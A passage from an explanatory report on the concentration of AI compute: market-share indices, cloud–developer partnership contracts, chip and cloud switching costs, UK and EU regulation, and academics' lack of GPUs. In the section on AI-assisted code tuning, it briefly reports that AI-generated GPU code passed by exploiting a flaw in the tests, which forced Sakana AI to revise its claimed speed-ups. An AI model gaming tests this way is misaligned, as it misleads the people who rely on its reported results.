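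Akimitsu calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, using figures available in July 2026.

| Layer | What the shares measure | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI models | Activity on one platform | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Revenue | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' market shares | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
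| Advanced packaging | Suppliers' market shares | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |

For example, shares of 29%, 20% and 13% for the three largest clouds would produce the cloud score of 1,410 (841 + 400 + 169). Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small firms that a source doesn't list separately, so each score is a minimum. In this example, if none of the smaller clouds had more than 5% of the market, they would add less than 200 points.

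Counting chips instead of revenue gives a similar result. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply an index between about 1,200 and 1,600. It would be near the bottom of that range if Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle owned equal amounts, and near the top if one of them owned almost as much as Google.

Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on models and clouds, the least concentrated layers. Memory and packaging are so much more concentrated that no reasonable correction would erase the difference, but the concentration score for models is weak evidence. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there in July 2026. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT and businesses that buy Claude through Amazon. The cloud score is also flawed because it covers ordinary storage and web hosting as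 well as AI.

The index also treats every company as independent, even though Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and OpenAI could for years rent only from Microsoft.

### Mapping the ties between companies

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) recorded relationships between organisations, such as one company supplying, investing in or owning another. They started with 36 model developers and ran Google searches for each one, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from the more than 13,000 documents they collected. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without those that appear only once or twice.

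The network can reveal loops that market shares don't show, such as a company investing in a customer that buys from a third company, which invests in the first. But because it counts relationships rather than sales, a small trial and a contract worth billions of dollars can each appear as one link. Cen and colleagues warn that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around large model developers. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft were among the 36 starting points, while Oracle, CoreWeave and TSMC were not, so the number of links a company has is a poor measure of its importance.

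### What the FTC found in the contracts

The most detailed evidence about these ties comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can order companies to hand over internal documents. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examines three partnerships as they stood in September 2024. The table shows the sums that the companies or the press had made public.

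| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's commitment to spend on its cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The figure of $4 billion for Anthropic's commitment to Amazon excludes anything it promised in return for the second half of Amazon's investment.

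The contracts also gave the cloud companies some influence over the developers. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic, so their influence came from contracts.

Much of what the cloud companies received was information. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and a document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. The developers received engineering help and discounts, some much larger than certain advertised ones. FTC staff could not tell whether other large customers had negotiated equally good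 prices.

Chips were part of the bargain too. Anthropic was helping Amazon develop Trainium, and at least one cloud company wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

The staff blacked out many names and details to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company did what. The staff reached no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law or harmed competition, and wrote that the partnerships "could" limit rivals' access to computing and make it harder for developers to change clouds. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious in the agency's press release, saying that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The documents show that the cloud companies had the means and some motive to favour their partners, but not how often anyone else went without chips as a result.

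### More suppliers and larger commitments

OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and reaffirmed this in 2023, but it now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft is also no longer the only large cloud provider that sells OpenAI's models.

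Anthropic has added suppliers even faster. In November 2025 it committed to spend $30 billion with Microsoft, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In April 2026, Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. It also agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

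These deals make each developer less dependent on any one cloud, but the developers have also promised to pay far more than they had in 2024.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

FTC staff call it "circular spending" when a cloud company invests in a developer that then spends much of the money on the investor's own cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer commits to buy $4 billion of computing from it, so that the developer is in effect paying for the computing with shares. If the computing costs the cloud company $2.4 billion to provide, the company has acquired a $4 billion stake for $2.4 billion, and it also reports $4 billion in sales.

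Not all cloud companies accept this description. At least one told the press that separate teams had negotiated its investment and the spending commitment. The FTC's documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

Critics worry that such deals make demand for computing look larger than it is, because suppliers fund some of the sales themselves. Cen and colleagues mention circular financing as a possible way to inflate companies' market values. The best reply is that developers now have large revenues of their own. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. At that rate, the $10.55 billion that Amazon and Google had invested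 by the time of the FTC report would have lasted about three months. Newer investments are larger, but much of the money Anthropic pays its suppliers must now come from customers.

That reply is weaker for multi-year commitments, which depend on revenue the developers have yet to earn. One cloud company told the FTC that it faced little risk even on these, because it could resell the computing or use it itself. That may be true if a small customer fails. But OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and if either stopped paying, a huge number of chips would reach the rental market at once. In November 2026, rents on some multi-year contracts fell by 30 to 40% without any such failure.

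### The scale of the build-out

Few companies can afford to compete at this scale. Epoch AI puts capital spending in 2025 at about $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. Amazon spent more than any of them, though a large minority of its spending went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. The companies don't report how much of this spending went to AI chips.

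Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to the essay on frontier labs. That is equivalent to about 3% of US economic output. Within the United States, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of output in the first quarter, twice its share before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, Epoch AI expected the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at the same pace.

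The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months. The record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Nvidia is also spending ahead of demand. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Orders on that scale may leave less memory and packaging capacity for rival chip designers.

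### Is ownership spreading?

Nvidia's recent sales suggest that chip ownership is spreading beyond the hyperscale companies. In the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer, hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products. AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. Total data-centre revenue grew 110%, which implies that hyperscale sales grew by only about 71% and that their share fell from about 69% to 56%.

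This is a real change in Nvidia's customers, but weaker evidence about who owns AI compute overall. Nvidia's figures leave out TPUs and Trainium chips, which belong mostly to Google and Amazon. Its "hyperscale" category also seems to include more than Epoch AI's five companies, which accounted for only slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026.

Neoclouds account for part of the growth. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and about 520,000 two years later. It has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so this part of the market is concentrated too. Some neoclouds also depend on the companies they compete with. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, who may think they are using Microsoft's machines.

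Oracle's capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, which gave customers a fourth large cloud to choose from. But Oracle is also one of the five hyperscalers, so its growth helped raise their combined share to 71%.

SpaceX is a newer kind of cloud provider because it rents computing power to companies whose models compete with its own. Its customers include Anthropic and Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else. SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

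Developers have also begun to acquire their own hardware. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 from Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them to Google. Anthropic would own the chips but still depend on a Google design. However, Epoch AI counts the chips at OpenAI's best-known data centre, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as belonging to Oracle.

If neoclouds keep gaining market share, customers could come to depend less on the large clouds and more on Nvidia. Google and Amazon offer their own chips, whereas CoreWeave runs almost entirely on Nvidia's. Nvidia also agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish and download open-weight models, which would give it more direct contact with the people who use its chips.

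## How hard is it to switch chips or clouds?

Developers can move deep learning off Nvidia's GPUs even at the largest scale, and Google and Anthropic already train leading models on other chips. But the move takes engineering work that is worthwhile only for customers with large computing bills. Most customers who leave a cloud company pay little in data-transfer fees, but they usually spend more on rewriting software and on services they have already committed to buy. British and European authorities have pushed data-transfer fees down, and on 8 December 2026 the European Commission placed Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under its rules for the largest digital platforms.

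### What ties developers to Nvidia

CUDA began as a way to program Nvidia's GPUs in C. It now includes libraries for matrix multiplication, neural-network operations and communication between GPUs, along with tools for finding errors and slow steps. Universities teach it, and an engineer who gets stuck can usually find someone who has already solved the problem. The OECD describes CUDA as effectively the industry standard.

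Translating CUDA code for another GPU is fairly easy. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has a system called HIP whose commands mostly match CUDA's one for one, and a program can convert many of them automatically. Making the translated code fast is much harder. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, for example, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64, and a tile size that suits one chip's fast memory may not suit the other's.

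Tuning software for a chip can matter as much as the chip itself, and a rival chip starts without most of the tuning done for Nvidia's. In 2024 Shah, Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention-3, a program for the attention step on Nvidia's H100. The previous version, written with an older Nvidia chip in mind, reached about 35% of the H100's peak speed, and the new one reached up to 75% doing the same arithmetic.

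SemiAnalysis measured the effect in December 2024 by comparing the H100 with AMD's MI300X. The AMD chip's advertised peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic was a third higher, but it was slower in tests of matrix multiplication, at about 620 trillion operations a second against the H100's 720 trillion. That was 47% of its advertised peak, compared with 73% for the H100. AMD has improved its software since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

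The OECD attributes AMD's small market share to AMD's late start in this market and the strong performance of Nvidia's chips, as well as to CUDA, so the share is a poor measure of how much CUDA matters.

### Software that runs on several chips

Most researchers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a framework that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2017, which picks a suitable routine for whatever chip is present. An ordinary model can therefore move to an AMD GPU with few or no changes. Switching is harder when the model needs an operation that someone wrote by hand for Nvidia's chips and that has no AMD version.

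Compilers reduce how often programmers must rewrite code to switch chips. Google's XLA takes the list of operations in a network and generates code for a TPU, a GPU or a CPU. It can also merge neighbouring steps. If a layer multiplies two matrices and then replaces the negative results with zero, XLA can do both before writing anything to main memory.

Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write their own fast GPU routines. The programmer describes what should happen to one tile of a matrix, and the compiler decides how to divide the work among threads and when to move data. OpenAI reported that a matrix multiplication written in fewer than 25 lines could match the speed of Nvidia's own library. The same program can run on AMD's GPUs, though the programmer may have to try other tile sizes to make it fast.

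AI models can now do some of this tuning. In early 2025, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues at Stanford gave models 250 PyTorch tasks and asked for faster GPU code. The best models beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. A few months later, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix routine used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Models have since become much better at programming, so neither result is a good guide to what they can do now.

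Generated code still needs careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, then had to revise its results because some of the generated code had exploited a flaw in the tests. Easier tuning also helps Nvidia, so it should narrow the gap mostly where a rival chip was slow because too few engineers had tuned code for it, as seems to have been the case with AMD's in 2024.

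### How a TPU differs from a GPU

Software can't hide every difference between chips, because some differences affect which network shape works best. The clearest case is Google's TPU, which does most of its arithmetic in a grid of multipliers called a systolic array. *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of Austin and colleagues' textbook, explains the array in detail.

The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one to a cell. Inputs then enter from the side. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the sum from the cell above, and passes the result down. The rent network's starting weights would fit in a two-by-two grid, with one column for unit A and one for unit B. The floor area, 5, enters the top row, where A's cell computes 1 × 5 = 5 and B's computes 2 × 5 = 10. The number of rooms, 2, enters the second row, where A's cell computes 5 + 1 × 2 = 7 and B's computes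 10 + (−3 × 2) = 4. The chip gets these totals for the two units without storing the partial sums in memory.

Real grids are 128 cells wide, or 256 on newer TPUs. In one TPU design, a single control core directs four of these grids and 2,048 ordinary arithmetic circuits, whereas each of an H100's 132 units can follow its own instructions. Using a single control core leaves more of the chip free for arithmetic, but it works badly for programs whose next step depends on the data.

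The chips also connect differently. Up to 256 H100s can be connected so that any GPU reaches any other in one step. A TPU links directly only to its four or six nearest neighbours, with the chips forming a loop in each direction. In a 16-by-16 group, a message may need 16 steps of about a microsecond each. But the number of links per chip stays the same as the group grows, so TPUs are much cheaper to wire together. The TPU v5p comes in groups of up to 8,960 chips.

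### A model that fits GPUs better

The attention step in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B uses matrices 64 numbers wide, a common size for models designed on GPUs. According to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, Google's recent TPUs work best with multiples of 256, so a TPU running this model fills the rest of its grid with zeros.

Only 64 of the 256 columns are useful in those multiplications, so at most a quarter of the grid does useful work. The loss for the whole model is smaller because attention is only one part of it. For example, if attention would take 10% of the running time on a grid that fits it, but takes four times as long on this one, the whole model takes 30% longer.

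An expert can write special code that fills more of the grid, but Google Cloud concedes that this doesn't match the model's performance on GPUs. The other remedy is to change the width to 128 or 256, as in Google's Gemma 4, but this would make the existing weights useless, and the owner would have to retrain the model.

Google, which sells TPUs, uses the example to argue that models with dimensions chosen for GPUs are an unfair test of its chips. That is reasonable for a developer about to train a new model, who can choose a width that suits the chip, but it doesn't help a business that wants to run a model someone else has already trained. Moving to a newer Nvidia chip can cause the same problem, since a model designed for the H100's generation may not make full use of Blackwell.

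### Who trains on other chips?

Google's TPUs are the most established alternative to GPUs. Both Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on them, and their production is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's supplier, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Because many were newer and faster, the combined computing power of the quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 40% of all the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

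Anthropic has arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts more TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Broadcom also makes chips to other companies' designs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. It also reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors the latest TPU was comparable to Nvidia's Rubin or better, though his company sells TPUs and has an interest in promoting them.

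Broadcom expected to sell $21.7 billion of AI chips in the quarter to about the end of October, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for nearly the same period. Revenue is a rough measure of scale, and this comparison probably understates how much computing Broadcom's customers got, because Nvidia's markup is so large.

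Amazon's Trainium chips have one very large outside user, Anthropic. In October 2025, Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips built for the company.

AMD's GPUs do a good deal of inference but less large-scale training. The best evidence that they can train a model properly is a small test from 2024, in which the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo model, with 7 billion weights, once on AMD GPUs in a Finnish supercomputer and once on Nvidia's. The two versions scored almost the same, but the test doesn't show how much extra engineering the AMD version needed. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the deal met certain targets. AMD wouldn't normally have to offer a customer so much if switching to its GPUs were easy.

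Some attempts to switch chips have failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Using several kinds of chip can also introduce new faults. In September 2025 Anthropic, which runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs, explained why some of Claude's answers had got worse for several weeks. One of the three causes was a fault in the XLA compiler for TPUs, which sometimes dropped the most likely next token. The company said each kind of chip needed its own optimisations.

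### When switching chips pays

If a company needs ten engineers for a year to move its models to another chip, at $200,000 per engineer, the switch costs $2 million. If the new chip does the same work for 20% less, the company must spend at least $10 million a year on computing to recover that cost within a year. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year at its current rate, so saving 20% on a tenth of that would save it $800 million a year. The insurer that needs two minutes of GPU time a day would save too little to justify switching.

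A new chip can be better value even if it is slower. In a hypothetical example from Google Cloud, a chip that costs $100 runs at 79% of the speed of one that costs $180, so it does 42% more work per dollar.

The calculation leaves out the risk of depending on one supplier after the move. Dozens of companies rent out H100s, but a company that tunes its models for Trainium can rent that chip only from Amazon. If Amazon raises the price, the company has to pay it or redo the engineering for another chip. TPUs still mostly carry the same risk with Google, though a very large customer like Anthropic can now buy them. XLA also makes it easier to leave TPUs, since a program written for them can usually run on GPUs too. AMD is the only one of the three alternatives that sells its chips to anyone who wants them, so it offers more protection against dependence on a single cloud company than you would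 expect from its market share.

Anthropic runs its work on three kinds of chip, but its cloud partners own virtually all of those chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

### What it costs to leave a cloud

Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free but charge them a fee, called an egress fee, to take it out. AWS's US list price for sending data over the internet starts at 9 cents a gigabyte and falls in steps to 5 cents for amounts above 150 terabytes a month. The table applies those prices to data moved within a single month.

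| Data moved | Example | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 terabytes | Ten years of the insurer's letters, scanned at 1 megabyte each | $1,580 |
| 100 terabytes | A large collection of text and images for training | $7,800 |
| 1,000 terabytes | A video archive | $53,800 |

The largest of these fees would cover about 100 days' rent for a server with eight H100s at October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. The others are small compared with the cost of staff. If two engineers spent three months moving the insurer's systems, their pay and overheads would cost $100,000.

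Since 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also waived the fee for transferring data out when a customer is leaving. The fee is still a problem for customers who want to use two clouds at once. A company that keeps its training data with AWS and sends 100 terabytes a month to a neocloud's GPUs would pay about $94,000 a year in transfer fees.

Spending commitments can cost much more. Suppose a firm has promised to spend $1 million a year with one cloud company, and a rival offers to do half the work for $350,000 instead of $500,000. Without the commitment, moving that half would cut the firm's total bill to $850,000. But because the firm still owes the first company $1 million, moving would raise the bill to $1.35 million, and even free service from the rival would not save it any money.

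Credits can tie a firm to a cloud early in its life. Google has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 of free cloud services. At the advertised price of $3.53 an hour, that would pay for about 99,000 hours on an H100, enough to train several small models. By the time the credits run out, the start-up has built its software around Google's services. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) lists credits among the advantages that large cloud companies have over new rivals. But many start-ups could not have afforded the GPUs without credits, and some collect them from several clouds in turn.

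Some AI software is easier to move between clouds than most other cloud services. An engineer can package a PyTorch training program with its libraries and run it on almost any company's Nvidia machines. The systems around the program are harder to move. An access rule written for AWS doesn't work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and neither do many of AWS's databases, monitoring tools and managed services, such as SageMaker. Staff who have spent years learning one company's system also need time to learn another.

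A firm that uses a finished model may find it even easier to switch clouds. The three largest clouds all sell Claude, so the insurer could move from Amazon to Microsoft by changing its contract, its access controls and the format of its requests. If it also switched models, it would have to repeat its tests on letters that staff had already sorted.

### What the UK has done

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied these barriers for nearly two years and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the agency consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let it impose rules on them. Each company had up to 40% of UK spending on cloud services. The investigation also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, though some may have stayed because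 they were satisfied.

The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the inquiry's objections as transfer fees, technical barriers to using several clouds, and Microsoft's software licences. It does not list spending commitments. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers who run the same software on Azure, so a firm that depends on that software pays extra to use another cloud.

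The CMA had earlier estimated that stronger competition could save UK customers more than £400 million a year, according to Travers Smith's *Cloud services what's the CMA's provisional verdict and why does it matter*. Those customers spent about £9 billion on cloud services in 2023, so the saving would be between 4 and 5%.

The CMA's board did not follow the recommendation. On 31 March 2026 it instead accepted a set of voluntary steps:

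- Both companies let UK customers transfer data free for 180 days when they switch. AWS had allowed 90 days and Microsoft 60. Moving a single service now counts as switching.
- Customers who use several clouds pay no more than it costs the company to send the data.
- The companies agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. AWS promised a free tier for these links. Microsoft expected its link with Google to open only in early 2027.

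AWS and Microsoft also agreed to write the fee terms into their UK contracts, so customers can enforce them. The CMA can't enforce the commitments because they are non-binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation*. Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud company Civo, predicted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact". Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft and would gain from stricter rules.

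The CMA reviewed progress after six months. On 16 October it said AWS and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The CMA accepted that switching fees had come down, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026).

On the same day, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) recommended strategic market status for Microsoft in business software, which includes Windows and Word. Amazon faces no such investigation. The status would let the agency address the licensing problem, on which it had seen no material progress by March. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists cloud licensing among the subjects for possible further work. The final decision is due in 2027, and any new rules would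 come after that.

### What the EU has done

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is much stricter about fees. Cloud companies may charge departing customers no more than the cost of the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. They can require at most two months' notice and normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically possible. They may still charge customers who use two clouds at once for transferring data between them, but only what the transfer costs.

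The EU Data Act doesn't treat penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges. A firm with two years left on a spending commitment can therefore move its data out for free in 2027 but still owe the money it committed to spend.

The Commission has also used the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies that many businesses rely on to reach their customers. It opened investigations of AWS and Azure in November 2025 and reached a preliminary view in June 2026. On 8 December it designated both as gatekeepers, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The two companies have six months to comply.

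*EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (The News International, June 2026) reported that neither cloud had met the law's usual numerical tests. One test counts monthly users among the public, which suits an app store better than a service for businesses. The Commission relied instead on the clouds' size, their long lead, and proprietary features that make it hard for customers to leave. It added that heavy investment in AI was strengthening their position.

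Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that the new duties include making data easier to move and letting customers switch between software services within each cloud. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission is still investigating whether a law written largely for consumer platforms can address problems specific to the cloud. Until that investigation ends, it will be unclear how much the designation will help firms move their AI work.

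### How Amazon and Microsoft reply

Amazon will challenge its designation as an EU gatekeeper in court, and Microsoft complains that the European Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Microsoft has a point about AI hardware, since Google owns more AI compute than anyone else. But the designation concerns cloud services as a whole, and Google is still well behind in cloud sales.

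AWS and Microsoft had already rejected the British findings. BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe* quotes them calling the market "dynamic and competitive" and pointing to rising investment in AI. The growth of CoreWeave and Oracle supports their claim, at least for customers who rent GPUs. Rising investment is weaker evidence of competition, because a company that expects to keep its customers also has good reason to invest.

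Amazon has also long pointed to falling prices, saying it has cut them more than a hundred times since 2006. In June 2025 it lowered the price of H100 machines by up to 44%. But hardware gets cheaper every year, so prices could fall even in a market with little competition. In January 2026, with GPUs scarce again, Amazon raised its price for reserving blocks of them by about 15%.

Many customers use several clouds, as the cloud companies note, but often one department uses AWS and another uses Azure, and neither could easily move its work. OpenAI and Anthropic have a real choice of suppliers because they are large enough that cloud companies compete for their business, and they can employ engineers to adapt their models. Even they had to make long spending commitments to get that choice.

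## Who is left short of computing power?

Universities, young companies and most countries have far less computing power than the companies that train frontier models. In 2024 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Four H100s would need about 20,000 years to do the arithmetic that went into GPT-6 Astra. Start-ups can rent GPUs, but in 2026 many had to commit for years and pay a large deposit. Renting and open-weight models have still let small groups use machines and models they could never have afforded to buy or train, which is enough for a good deal of research.

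### Four GPUs for a few days

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academic AI researchers what hardware they could use for a single experiment. Researchers could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could have four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and one professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer. Two thirds rated their institution's machines three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41% could not run a job across more than one machine.

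The survey reached only 50 people, at 35 institutions, through social media, word of mouth and academic chat channels, and researchers short of GPUs may have been keener to answer. But published papers point to the same number. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the hardware that researchers reported in papers at three leading conferences on language technology. In 2025 the median setup had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations a second, the same as four A100s, the generation before the H100.

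Few academics rent GPUs, and 85% of respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for cloud computing. Price is one reason. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from AWS for five years. Buying is worthwhile for a university whose researchers queue for GPUs, because they can keep the server busy.

Four H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation do about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs:

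4 GPUs × 720 hours × 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU-hour ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹

That is about 2,500 times as much as AlexNet's two cards could have done in six days, so academics can do far more than they could in 2012. But the largest training runs have grown much faster. Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, was 120,000 times as large as the month's work in this example, and GPT-6 Astra's was about 240,000 times as large. The typical researcher in the survey had even less computing power than the example assumes. Four A100s running for a week do about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the month's total.

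Good software helps when computing power is short. Khandelwal and colleagues tried many combinations of faster routines and memory-saving methods, then estimated how long it would take to repeat the training of Pythia, a family of open models. The table shows their shortest estimates in days.

| Size of Pythia model | 4 RTX 3090 gaming cards | 4 A100s | 4 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion weights | 77 | 18 | 8 |
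| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 |

With default settings, the smallest of these models would take 41 days to train on four A100s instead of 18. The researchers timed a few training steps and multiplied to estimate the total, so the figures leave out queues, crashes and failed attempts. Even so, a group willing to wait can train a model with a billion weights, though most groups can't train one with 7 billion.

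### How the gap changes research

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic labs produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. Both counts use lists from Epoch AI, which chooses models partly for record results and citations. The lists show who builds prominent models, but they leave out most good academic work.

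The evidence that academics have changed what they study is less direct. Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, Besiroglu and colleagues found that a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. But companies may simply have moved into the commercially promising subfields, which also need more compute. Academics did turn to models that companies had released, though. At NeurIPS, a leading conference, the number of papers on Google's BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

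When few groups have enough computing power to run large experiments, the field takes longer to find out why something works. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. Researchers first credited its success to the training method, in which the model had to tell the right caption from wrong ones. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that it took three years for controlled experiments to show that this explanation was exaggerated. They argue that the field would have explored more alternatives if more groups could have run such experiments.

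Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, worries more about scrutiny, because groups without industrial computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems. GPUs alone wouldn't fix that, because outsiders would also need the training code to know exactly what to run. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it.

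The gap in research spending between universities is also widening. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report figures for 57 American computing departments. In the latest year, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

### How sellers ration GPUs

A start-up can get money for GPUs more easily than a university department can, but money is not always enough. When GPUs are scarce, sellers raise prices and also favour customers who sign long contracts for large amounts. A provider that has borrowed to build a data centre needs income for years, and a three-month customer might leave it with idle machines.

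In December 2026, Aran Khanna, who runs the start-up Archera, said customers for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU, had to sign for two years, accept a minimum payment and pay 25 to 30% upfront (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Archera insures customers against commitments they don't use, so Khanna benefits if such terms look frightening. But the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reports similar terms in *硅谷AI现状*, with up to 30% paid in advance, and adds that some providers wanted start-ups to find a guarantor.

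A deposit of 25 to 30% on a two-year contract equals six or seven months' rent. A start-up that needs 64 GPUs for three months to train one model would pay about $840,000 in rent, assuming a rate of $6 per GPU per hour. A two-year contract for the same GPUs would cost $6.7 million, and the upfront deposit of $1.7 million to $2 million would be at least twice the three months' rent. The start-up could try to sublet the GPUs for the other 21 months, but rents might fall.

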